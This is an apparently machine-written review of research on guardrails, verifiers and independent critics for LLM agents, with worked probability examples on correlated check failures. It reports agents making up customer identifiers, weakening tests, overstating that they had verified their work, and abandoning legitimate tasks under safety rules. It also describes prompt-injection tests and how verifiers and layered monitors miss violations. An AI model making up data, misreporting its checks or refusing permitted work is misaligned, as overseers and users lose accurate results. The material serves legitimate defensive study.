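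Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests, with 700 safe successes, 200 unsafe successes and 100 failures. A guardrail then stops 180 of the unsafe runs and, by mistake, 20 of the safe ones.

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Guardrail, agent never recovers | 680 | 20 | 300 |
| Guardrail, agent recovers half the time | 780 | 20 | 200 |

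The guardrail blocks the same 200 runs in both cases, but safe successes fall by 20 in one and rise by 80 in the other. If *U* is the number of unsafe runs it stops, *G* the number of safe runs it stops and *r* the share of stopped runs that the agent still completes safely, the change in safe successes is

rU − (1 − r)G

This is positive when r > G/(U + G). A guardrail therefore raises the yield when the agent's recovery rate exceeds the share of blocked runs that were false alarms, which is 10% here. Below that rate, the shop may still want the guardrail, because a failed request usually costs less than an improper payment.

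### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured these outcomes on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from *τ-bench*. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three architectures:

- In the baseline, the model calls tools directly.
- In TRIAD, the same model plays three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a verifier checks it against general criteria before it runs.
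- TRIAD-SAFETY is identical except that the verifier's prompt also contains the company's policy rules.

Running every combination three times produced 2,970 episodes. A script checked the records for three kinds of violation: changing an account before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit confirmation, and using an identifier the agent had made up. The table lists safe success first and unsafe success second.

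| Model and tasks | Direct tool calls | TRIAD | TRIAD-SAFETY |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% / 22.7% | 0.7% / 24.7% | 0.0% / 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% / 21.2% | 0.0% / 20.0% | 0.6% / 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% / 28.0% | 5.3% / 20.7% | 4.7% / 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% / 2.3% | 4.4% / 1.2% | 2.9% / 2.6% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke policy, yet safe success stayed below 5% in eleven of the twelve settings. The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without the verifier, and adding it never lowered safe success. In the best case, GLM on airline tasks, TRIAD-SAFETY cut unsafe success by about seven percentage points and raised safe success by four.

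Most violations involved identifiers. The rule covers any identifier that does not come from data the agent has retrieved. In one retail episode, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated system accepted it. The audit flagged this kind of violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS's retail episodes. Read literally, the rule would also cover an order number typed by the customer, so the strictness of the audit may partly explain the near-zero safe success.

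The verifier could reject a proposal and return a critique up to three times in a turn. After the third rejection, the harness accepted the last proposal anyway so that the episode could continue. This rule would be dangerous in a real refund system, and it could have distorted the results. Sah and colleagues therefore re-analysed the records, counting any run with three consecutive rejections as a failure (a hard abort). Only 28 episodes had reached that point, fewer than 1.5% of those with a verifier, and only one of them had gone on to succeed, so the overall success rates barely changed.

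The hard-abort analysis shows that only one episode succeeded after a forced acceptance, so almost all the unsafe successes must have contained a violation that the verifier let through without objection. That is hard to reconcile with 94% interception unless the figure leaves out most of the made-up identifiers. Sah and colleagues conclude that the verifiers are good at identifying violations and the agents are bad at recovering, but their data suggest that the verifiers also miss violations. They acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell where an identifier came from, and they propose using code to trace each one to an earlier tool result.

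More retries wouldn't have helped. Over 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the verifier accepted, and in the 28 stuck episodes the verifier rejected all three proposals for the same reason. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the turn limit helped only up to 30 turns.

The recovery rates should also be compared with overall success rates. GPT-OSS succeeded in about 21% of the airline episodes that included a block, counting unsafe successes, which is close to its overall airline success rate of 23.3%. Across both models, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes without a rejection or tool error, 18.7% of those with only a verifier rejection, and 7.7% of those with both a rejection and a tool error. For GPT-OSS, the near-zero recovery that Sah and colleagues report on retail tasks is based on only three safety rejections.

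The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The two TRIAD versions used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as direct tool calls, because the planner and verifier ran at every step, even when nothing was wrong. No version had a verifier without a planner, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the extra tokens came from the guardrail.

### Blocking with little loss of work

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) report a more favourable result in *RAIL Guard* for a guardrail that their own company develops. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 400 scenarios that called for a tool, in areas such as finance, health data and system administration. A model-based check assessed each proposed tool call before it ran. In the fullest version, the agent could revise its plan after a block.

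Without a guardrail, the agents behaved safely in 89.4% of cases. Blocking alone raised this to 92.3%, and adding revision raised it to 92.9%. The completion rate for legitimate tasks barely changed, from 70.2% to 71.3%. A figure caption lists 34% to 38% instead, perhaps with a different denominator. The false alarm rate stayed around 2%.

The gain is modest, since two thirds of the unsafe calls still went through. It also varied by model, with the unsafe rate falling from 9.6% to 4.0% for Gemini but only from 16.8% to 14.0% for GPT-5.3. The experiment gives little evidence about recovery, because the agents attempted only 31 revisions and the difference between blocking alone and blocking with revision was not statistically significant (p = 0.61). Reassuringly, the agents did not switch to a different unsafe tool in any of the 31 revisions.

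### Stopping too early

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) condensed 461 records of coding agents misbehaving into 15 conditional rules. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, and what to do instead. For example, an agent fixing a bug must not weaken the failing test unless the task is to correct the test. The harness adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions but never intercepts an action, so it is not a guardrail in the strict sense. The study does show how an agent behaves when told to avoid an action.

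Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Each task combined legitimate work with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with abnormal actions was 69.0% without the rules and 26.7% with them. Full success, which required safe conduct and completion of all the legitimate work, rose from 21.7% to 35.0% with the rules.

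But the rules also made the agent give up work it should have done. Three reviewers judged that legitimate work went undone in 55 of the 300 runs because of the rules. In 29 of those runs, the rules had also prevented an abnormal action, so the agent avoided the trap but then abandoned the rest of the task. The agent refused or skipped legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, which may have influenced these judgements.

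A guardrail can also help some tasks and harm others, leaving the total unchanged. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) changed the computer environment in 45 ordinary desktop tasks so that the easiest route would do damage. In one task, the agent had to clear YouTube history from a browser that also held other history it should keep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the tasks while Gemini 3 Pro checked its proposed actions, and three rejections in a row ended the run.

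The agent succeeded safely in 28 of 45 runs, both with and without the guardrail. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that had been safe. The other 15 unsafe runs still finished unsafely. The main obstacle was weak detection. The guardrail had judged 80% of individual actions correctly in a separate test, but only 50% of those taken from these modified tasks. With so few tasks, a slightly better guardrail could have looked much better or no better.

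### What explains the difference?

Part of the gap between *The Verifier Tax* and *RAIL Guard* arises because they score safety differently. Verma and colleagues score the response to one scenario at a time, while Sah and colleagues call a whole conversation unsafe if any action in it breaks a rule. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its actions, and each violation is independent of the others, about 65% of its ten-action conversations will contain at least one violation. The same behaviour could therefore look 90% safe by the first measure and 35% safe by the second.

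The effect of a block also depends on the task. Annotators labelled Verma and colleagues' scenarios in advance as safe or unsafe. When the whole request is unsafe, blocking it prevents no legitimate work. In *τ-bench* and in Dai and Wang's tasks, the agent still has legitimate work to finish after the block.

After a guardrail blocks an action, the agent can complete the task only if it has another way to do so. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested the same seven open-weight models in two situations. In the first, the documentation for a public database gave a slightly wrong name for a search filter. Databases often ignore a filter they don't recognise and return a plausible but wrong count. When the harness rejected the unknown name, the agents could correct it, and right answers rose from 3.5% to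 69.5%. In the second, the database kept returning wrong counts. When the harness withheld them, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, but right answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly had no way to get the true number.

The best controlled evidence concerns how the guardrail responds, and it comes from Sun and colleagues' tests of a system called TRIAD, which is unrelated to the planner, actor and verifier system of the same name described above. Its guardrail reads the agent's plan before each action and either lets it proceed, refuses it, or sends it back with written feedback on what to change. The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The agent should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task.

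The table shows averages over four agents (Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1) for attacks that arrived in a tool's result. Tri-Guard is a trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, so the last two rows compare the same model before and after training.

| Guardrail | User's task completed | Attack succeeded | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 69.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 26.5% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
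| Tri-Guard | 72.7% | 7.8% | 16.1% |

Some runs may have completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Even if every successful attack occurred in such a run, safe success would be at least 65% with Tri-Guard and at most 26.5% with the untrained version. The agents and tasks were the same, so the difference came from the guardrail. Before training, it tended to refuse any contaminated plan. Training taught it to request a revision that left out the attacker's part, but the trained version let slightly more attacks through.

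Of 1,885 plans that Tri-Guard sent back, 93.4% reached a final decision after one revision, and only 2.5% hit the limit of three. This agrees with Sah and colleagues' finding that agents either satisfy the verifier quickly or get stuck.

The agent's own ability probably matters too, but the evidence is less direct. With Tri-Guard in place, the four agents completed between 51% and 74% of the tasks when the attacker's instructions were in the user's request. Companies that deploy stronger agents report that they often recover after a block. Anthropic writes that Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, but gives no rate. According to Claw Times, OpenAI found that Codex recovered by itself after more than half of rejections. Neither account shows whether the final work was correct. Nobody has repeated *The Verifier Tax* with models this strong, so its low rates of safe success may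 not apply to current agents.

The most useful change a builder can make is probably to the refusal message. If the message is only "Refund denied", the agent has to guess what was wrong and what to do next. A better message would be "The customer paid $144, so propose that amount or less, and continue with the exchange request", which identifies the fault, gives a permitted alternative and includes the remaining work.

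### Checking the state before a retry

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether its action took effect. If the refund tool times out, for example, the payment service may have already paid the customer, in which case a second attempt would pay them twice.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put a state check between the failure and the retry. After an unclear result, the harness waits briefly and queries the outside system for the change. If the change is there, the harness reports success, and if it is missing, the harness tries again. If the answer is still unclear, it waits and checks again, up to a limit. Each attempt also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise and ignore repeated requests.

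They tested this in a simulator with Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite model and two workflows, running each condition 25 times. One workflow was to create a customer account, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the state check raised task success from 64% to 100% and cut runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. A run with a duplicate could still count as a success, another kind of unsafe success, because the test checked the customer's record and not the number of messages sent.

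A separate run on the same workflow, with a medium fault rate, compared the parts of the method.

| After an unclear failure | Task success | Runs with duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the action is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking produced the gain, and adding retries seems to have reduced it. In each row the two figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that duplicates accounted for nearly all the failures in this run. A retry can create a duplicate even after a check, because the check may run before the system shows the change. The eight-point difference between the last two rows is too small to show that retrying is harmful, and a system where more actions actually fail would need retries more. The state checks were also written by hand for these two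 workflows. A check that confirmed only that an account existed would not detect that the service had yet to activate it.

Dip and colleagues' results support the same caution about retries. When their harness sent every call twice without checking, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for their own method. That method checks whether counts from the database add up. The number of records that match conditions A and B, plus the number that match A but not B, must equal the number that match A. The harness runs the extra queries itself and withholds any count that fails this check.

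They also tried passing the count to the agent with a warning that it had failed the check. The seven open-weight models still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time, barely below the 74.0% with no check at all. Telling the models they could answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate to 18.2%, though it ranged from zero to 59% across individual models. Results also varied among newer models. With the warning alone, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 11.3% of runs, while the related models Terra and Luna did so in 53.9% and 63.2%. When the harness withheld the count, none of the three gave wrong answers in more than 1.4% of runs.

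## Does a separate reviewer do better than self-checking?

When an agent reviews its own work, it brings the same assumptions that produced the work, which a separate critic may not share. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches across 17 designs and seven coding models. The critic gave the largest average gains and cost less than the most effective forms of self-checking. But the critic differed from the coding agent in several ways, and other studies suggest that some of those differences matter much more than others.

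### Four layers of checking

The 17 designs fall into four layers, according to when the harness steps in and who does the checking.

- Initial instructions (two designs) tell the agent before it starts to run its finished work as a user would, read the real output and fix what is wrong.
- Reminders (three designs) repeat this advice during the work, either after each edit or every third turn, up to four times. Agents rarely checked as they went without them. They ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their edits before editing again or stopping.
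- Completion gates (eight designs) act when the agent tries to finish. Some ask it to inspect or rerun its work. Others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no such check has taken place.
- Independent review (four designs) gives the work to a critic in a fresh context. The critic lists the task's requirements, weights them by importance, and runs its own tests in the agent's workspace. If it objects, the agent receives the unmet requirements and revises.

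In the standard version of the fourth layer, the harness accepts the revision without a second review, so the critic can give feedback but can't stop a bad final version. A shop that wanted the critic to hold refunds would also need it to review the revision.

### Average gains and costs

The agents worked on two sets of automatically graded tasks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line jobs such as configuring a web server, and SWE-bench Verified contains reported problems in real software projects. With no added checking, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

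For each layer, the table gives the range of average gains across its designs, in percentage points. Completion gates that prompt a check are listed separately from those that reject the work. Costs are multiples of the baseline, with Terminal-Bench first. The last column counts the cases in which a model did worse on a benchmark with the design than without it.

| Layer | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Cost | Results below baseline |
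|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 / 0.93–0.94 | 9 of 28 |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 / 0.85–0.89 | 11 of 42 |
| Gates that ask for a check | 0.7 to 4.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 | 1.13 / 1.20 (one design) | 22 of 70 |
| Gates that reject the work | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 / 1.48–1.56 | 5 of 42 |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 / 1.00–1.04 | 5 of 56 |

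The best critic designs removed between a fifth and a quarter of the failures on each benchmark. Reminders helped less but sometimes cut the total cost, because the agents wrote less.

On SWE-bench, gates that rejected all work without looking at it, and told the agent it was unfinished, gained almost as much as the best critic. Part of a critic's benefit may therefore come from making the agent keep working. The critic's advantage on SWE-bench is mostly that it saves steps, because it can approve good work, whereas a blanket rejection always sends the agent back, typically for 12 to 19 more steps. Asking for self-criticism often spoiled right answers in the reasoning tests described earlier, but a coding agent can run its program after a rejection and see whether anything is wrong.

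In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates on log lines containing an IP address. In the baseline run, its pattern passed all 39 of its own final tests but failed the grader, because it matched only dates that came after the address. In another run, the critic tried a line with the date first and reported the missed match, and the agent fixed the pattern. In a third, a blanket rejection led the agent to find and fix the same mistake on its own.

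On another task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed the agent's own checks. The critic then tried a transaction that took a balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out, which broke the record format. The agent fixed the error. The baseline agent compared a few of its own cases and declared success, but it failed the task.

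The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost $1.19 per million output tokens. That is less than a quarter of the price of the two larger Qwen models it reviewed, but four times the price of DeepSeek V4-Flash. A more expensive critic would change the cost ratio.

### When checking made results worse

Some designs helped one model and hurt another. A completion gate that asked the agent to run and check its work raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. The initial instructions lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's score by 8.3 points when placed in the user's message. The effect of independent review also varied, but its worst result was a loss of only 3.4 points. With independent review, Kimi gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points on SWE-bench, while its results on Terminal-Bench ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 8.3.

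Kimi also had the clearest case of checking that did damage. Its task was to set up a server that publishes a web page from each of two branches of a code repository. The agent finished and reported that it had verified the full workflow. The harness then prompted it to run the system the way people would use it, so the agent pushed test text to both branches. The server published the text, and the run failed because the agent left it there. In the baseline run, the same model put the required text back before finishing and passed. Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task while following its initial instructions to test. It deleted the repository to prepare for another trial and lost the part that deployed the pages.

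An agent that tests its own work can change that work in the process. The critic's instructions forbid it from changing the work and confine its test files to a temporary folder. The danger is greater for the refund agent, because a real test of the payment tool would pay the customer. Its reviewer should be able to read the order and payment records but have no tool that can change them.

### What the critic should see

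Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared critics that saw only the task and the agent's changes with critics that also saw the full record of the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. They also compared critics that drew up their checklist from the task alone with critics that also tried to disprove the agent's claims about its work.

| Critic sees | Checklist drawn from | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
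|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Task | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Changes | Task and agent's claims | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Full record | Task | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Full record | Task and agent's claims | 8.4 | 6.1 |

The full record helped on Terminal-Bench but not, on average, on SWE-bench, and it made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive. The two checklists are harder to compare because their baselines differ. The 5.9-point gain was measured from a baseline of 56.8%, while the other designs used 55.1%, and the critic with that gain had slightly higher final accuracy than the critic in the first row.

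Another test used 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. People compared each result with the baseline version without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons the checked version won minus the share it lost. Critics that saw only the changes scored 21.2 points, and those that saw the full record scored 13.2. Requiring the critic to look at the rendered result raised these scores to 23.8 and 21.6. The self-checking designs scored between −3.2 and 2.7.

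These averages depend heavily on Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between 71 and 92 points with a critic. Across the other six models, the four critic designs averaged between about 4 and 13 points, which still favours the critic over self-checking, but by a much smaller margin. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend showing the critic the task and the changes by default. That is a sensible way to save money, but their evidence doesn't show that giving the critic the full record does harm.

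### More rounds and more critics

A harness can have the critic review each new revision, or send the same work to several critics. On Terminal-Bench, both raised accuracy further, by up to about 3.5 points.

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
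| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The first round of review added 5.9 points to the baseline, the second added 2.9, and the next two together added only 0.5. In each later round, the critic reran the tests that had failed and checked whether the revision had broken anything that worked before. The second-round gain is an average, and results again differed by model. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, while Kimi fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

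When several critics reviewed the same work, none saw the others' findings, and a single objection was enough to send the work back. The agent received all the objections together and revised once. Four critics cost 19% less than four rounds, for nearly the same accuracy, because the main agent ran less. The critics themselves cost about 14 cents per run in both cases.

None of the 17 designs combines two layers. A builder can't add the average gain from reminders to the gain from a critic, because reminders may already have removed some of the errors the critic would have found.

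### How much the comparison can support

The sample was small. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose 31 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and about 30 from SWE-bench, and planned three runs of each task for each model and design. For most models, one run changes the Terminal-Bench score by 1.2 points, so many of the individual gains and losses come from a difference of only a few runs. The researchers also chose tasks partly by how often agents solved them without checking, to leave room for improvement, so the gains could be smaller on the full benchmarks.

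Nearly all the designs share one baseline for each model, so if a model was unlucky in its baseline runs, every design would appear to help it. This may have happened with Qwen3.8-Max, which gained at least four points on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs. Comparing designs with each other largely avoids this problem. The best critic beat the best completion gate by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench but by only 0.4 points on SWE-bench, a difference of two or three runs out of about 600. The evidence that a critic is more accurate than a good completion gate therefore comes mainly from Terminal-Bench, while the critic's cost advantage appears on both benchmarks.

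The tests also covered only one critic model, and none of the coding agents was as strong as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Fresh context or a different model?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used a critic that started in a fresh context, ran its own tests and was a different model from the agent. They changed all three at once, so their results can't show which change produced the gain.

A fresh context alone may add little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model reviewed each piece either in the session that had produced it or in a new one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct, was 27.1% in the old session and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that was not statistically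 significant. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), however, found that one review in a fresh session worked better than repeated reviews in the original session, so a builder who has time for another review should probably run it in a new session.

Using a different model helped more. One fresh review by the original model and one by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than the original model at reviewing this work. All of these comparisons rest on weak records, because for the same-model reviews Song had only transcribed findings, with no raw output, and left out one run whose origin was doubtful.

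The effect of review may also depend on which model reviews the other. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) cites work on Claude and Codex in which it did, and in which some answers got worse after a review changed them.

### The same model with better evidence

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, kept the model fixed and changed how it checked. Their agent attempts each task ten times. The same model then examines the attempts in three steps, each with access to the original files:

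1. A disagreement resolver looks for claims on which the attempts differ and tests the competing versions against the files.
2. A consensus challenger, in a separate context, looks for mistakes in the claims that all the attempts share, and for requirements that all of them missed.
3. A fresh context reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it.

In the worked example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report and give 100 million, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million. The resolver establishes from the version history that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger finds that the currency should be euros. Voting could not have exposed this error because all three attempts labelled the figure as dollars.

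The researchers tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on five benchmarks of office, business and coding work. They also disabled each investigation in turn and ran a version with both investigations in one context. Scores are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
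| Model also checks the files, then picks one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Model checks the files, picks one and revises it | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Full system | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Resolver only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Challenger only | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Both investigations in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Full system without written checking guides | 51.3 | 53.8 |

Reading ten attempts and choosing one added almost nothing for Gemini and one point for Opus. Letting the same model check the files added another one or two points, so evidence from outside the attempts seems to matter more than a second opinion on them. The checking guides, which describe common faults and how to test for them, added about two more points.

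With Opus, the resolver alone raised the score by 4.7 points, the challenger alone by 3.0, and both together by 6.5. The two investigations found partly different errors, but some of the gain is common to both because each single version also included the final revision step. Merging their contexts lowered the score by only 0.8 points on average, but it did so on every benchmark with both models. Because even the merged version worked in a new context, this comparison measures the benefit of keeping the two investigations apart, not the benefit of separating the checker from the original agent.

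In the records examined from one benchmark, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it left many shared errors in place. In about 70% of those cases, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step.

This design costs much more than a single critic. Choosing among ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, on top of the cost of the attempts themselves. Adding revision roughly tripled those figures.

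Strong current models can't reliably judge finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 to accept or reject finished implementations, without telling them who had written the code. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

An accurate outside signal helped even when it gave little detail. In another experiment, ten agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. When the code failed hidden tests, the harness told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when it named the failing test. With repairs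 allowed, the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test also rose by 3 to 9 points.

These results help explain how a critic can be useful even though its verdicts alone may be little better than chance. If the critic provides a failing test, the agent can reproduce the failure before changing its work.

### Checks that did nothing

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) provide unusually full evidence of checks that failed in *Vestrum*. They built an automated search that reads an agent's failures, proposes changes to its harness, tries them on a few development tasks and keeps those that help. The table lists checks that their searches tried on Terminal-Bench and did not keep. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, and costs are multiples of the agent's cost without the check.

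| Check | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes and grades its own tests before a fix | Same as no check | 1.3 |
| Agent must fill in a record before its first edit | No gain | not given |
| One check when the agent tries to stop | Acted once, changed no result | not given |
| Agent grades itself on each requirement | Gains on two tasks, losses elsewhere | 1.9 |
| Separate reviewer reads the finished work | No hidden test improved, one new loss | 2.1 |
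| Separate auditor runs difficult test cases | One task improved, no clear gain over six | 3.2 (tokens) |

According to the development notes, "the author cannot grade its own adversary". Some of the agent's tests calculated the expected answer with the same formula as its fix, so they would pass whether or not the fix was right. In other cases, a test failed and the agent dismissed it as faulty.

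The separate reviewer found real bugs, but fixing them didn't change any hidden-test results, which is evidence that not every outside reviewer helps. Unlike the critic in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' study, that reviewer could only read. The auditor could run code, but it showed no clear gain either. However, the search used so few development tasks that it could easily have missed an improvement of five or six points.

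Checking every finished answer did more harm than good in two tests of agents with long-term memory. In one, an auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing five and spoiling nine. In the other, an auditor changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse, three of them by replacing a correct answer with a statement that the matter was uncertain. When the first auditor was limited to questions about counts and current states, and told to keep the draft unless the raw record contradicted it, it repaired six answers and spoiled four. The trials used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

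The self-checks that the search kept act earlier, before the agent commits to an intermediate result. In one environment, where the agent has to work out hidden rules, the harness holds back a proposed rule until the rule agrees with every observation in the log. When Parashar and colleagues switched this check off in final tests with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the average score fell from 70.8 to 64.1. Switching off the checks in a test of questions about long conversations lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%. In both cases, the checks compare the agent's work with a record, and reflection also tended to help when it did this.

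Even a check that the search kept may have done nothing, because the search accepted or rejected changes in bundles. On Terminal-Bench, the search kept a rule that blocks the agent's first edit until it has written down what must stay true and prepared a test. Another instruction in the same bundle already made the agent do both, so the rule had nothing to block during development.

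## How much should each further check add in theory?

Builders usually justify another check by multiplying miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the example of a rule layer that misses 13.4% of the actions it should block and a model judge that misses 10.5%. If they fail independently, only 1.4% of bad actions get past both. With more layers the product soon becomes tiny. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies assumed miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% to get 0.045%. Once it allows for correlated failures, the estimate rises to between 0.8% and 8.2%. (Its printed formula actually gives about 0.3% and 4.3% for those inputs, which is still 7 to 95 times the simple product.)

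The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) warns that two safety barriers may share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure. Two checks on an agent may likewise use the same model or prompt, or read the same order record.

### Two checks

If two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, their joint miss rate is exactly

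p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the refund shop adds a second evaluator with the same error rates as the first, 20% misses and 5% false alarms. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%. The first term, 4%, is the joint miss rate if the misses were independent, and the second term corrects for correlation. The second evaluator therefore catches 56% of the errors that the first one missed, compared with 80% if the misses were independent.

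False alarms combine differently from misses because, as Yang points out, a single layer is enough to raise a false alarm, while a bad action gets through only if every layer misses it. Correlation between the two evaluators therefore reduces the total number of false alarms, since they more often reject the same good decisions. The table applies the same correlation to both kinds of error, for 1,000 requests of which the agent decides 900 correctly.

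| | One evaluator | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions released | 855 | 812 | 825 |
| Wrong decisions released | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Share of released decisions that are right | 97.7% | 99.5% | 98.9% |

Correlation between checks increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each check misses fewer errors. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which two steps each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298. They fail together 1.67% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. In general, if two checks each have miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the second misses a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the errors the first missed. That share stays above ρ however small p becomes. If the correlation remains at 0.3, better evaluators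 will lower the joint miss rate, but the second will still miss at least 30% of the errors that get past the first.

A second check can add little even when the correlation between the two checks' misses is low, because unequal miss rates limit how high the correlation can go. If one check misses 5% of bad cases and another misses 20%, the largest possible correlation is 0.46. At that value, the weaker check misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it catches nothing new. The joint miss rate, the share of bad cases that both checks miss, is easier to interpret than the correlation, and builders can measure it directly.

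With three or more checks, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate the joint miss rate. The same paper on security agents gives two cases in which each of three steps fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. All three fail together 4% of the time in one case and 27% in the other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the corresponding result for groups of models that answer the same question. A builder with three checks therefore has to count how often all three miss the same case.

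### Why independent work can still fail together

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, modelled how such versions can fail on the same inputs. Suppose that each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. For any given input, two independently written versions fail independently. Over all inputs, however, the chance that both fail is

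(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, when one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, so all failures come from the other four, which make up the remaining 1%. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates gives a 0.0034% chance that both fail, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

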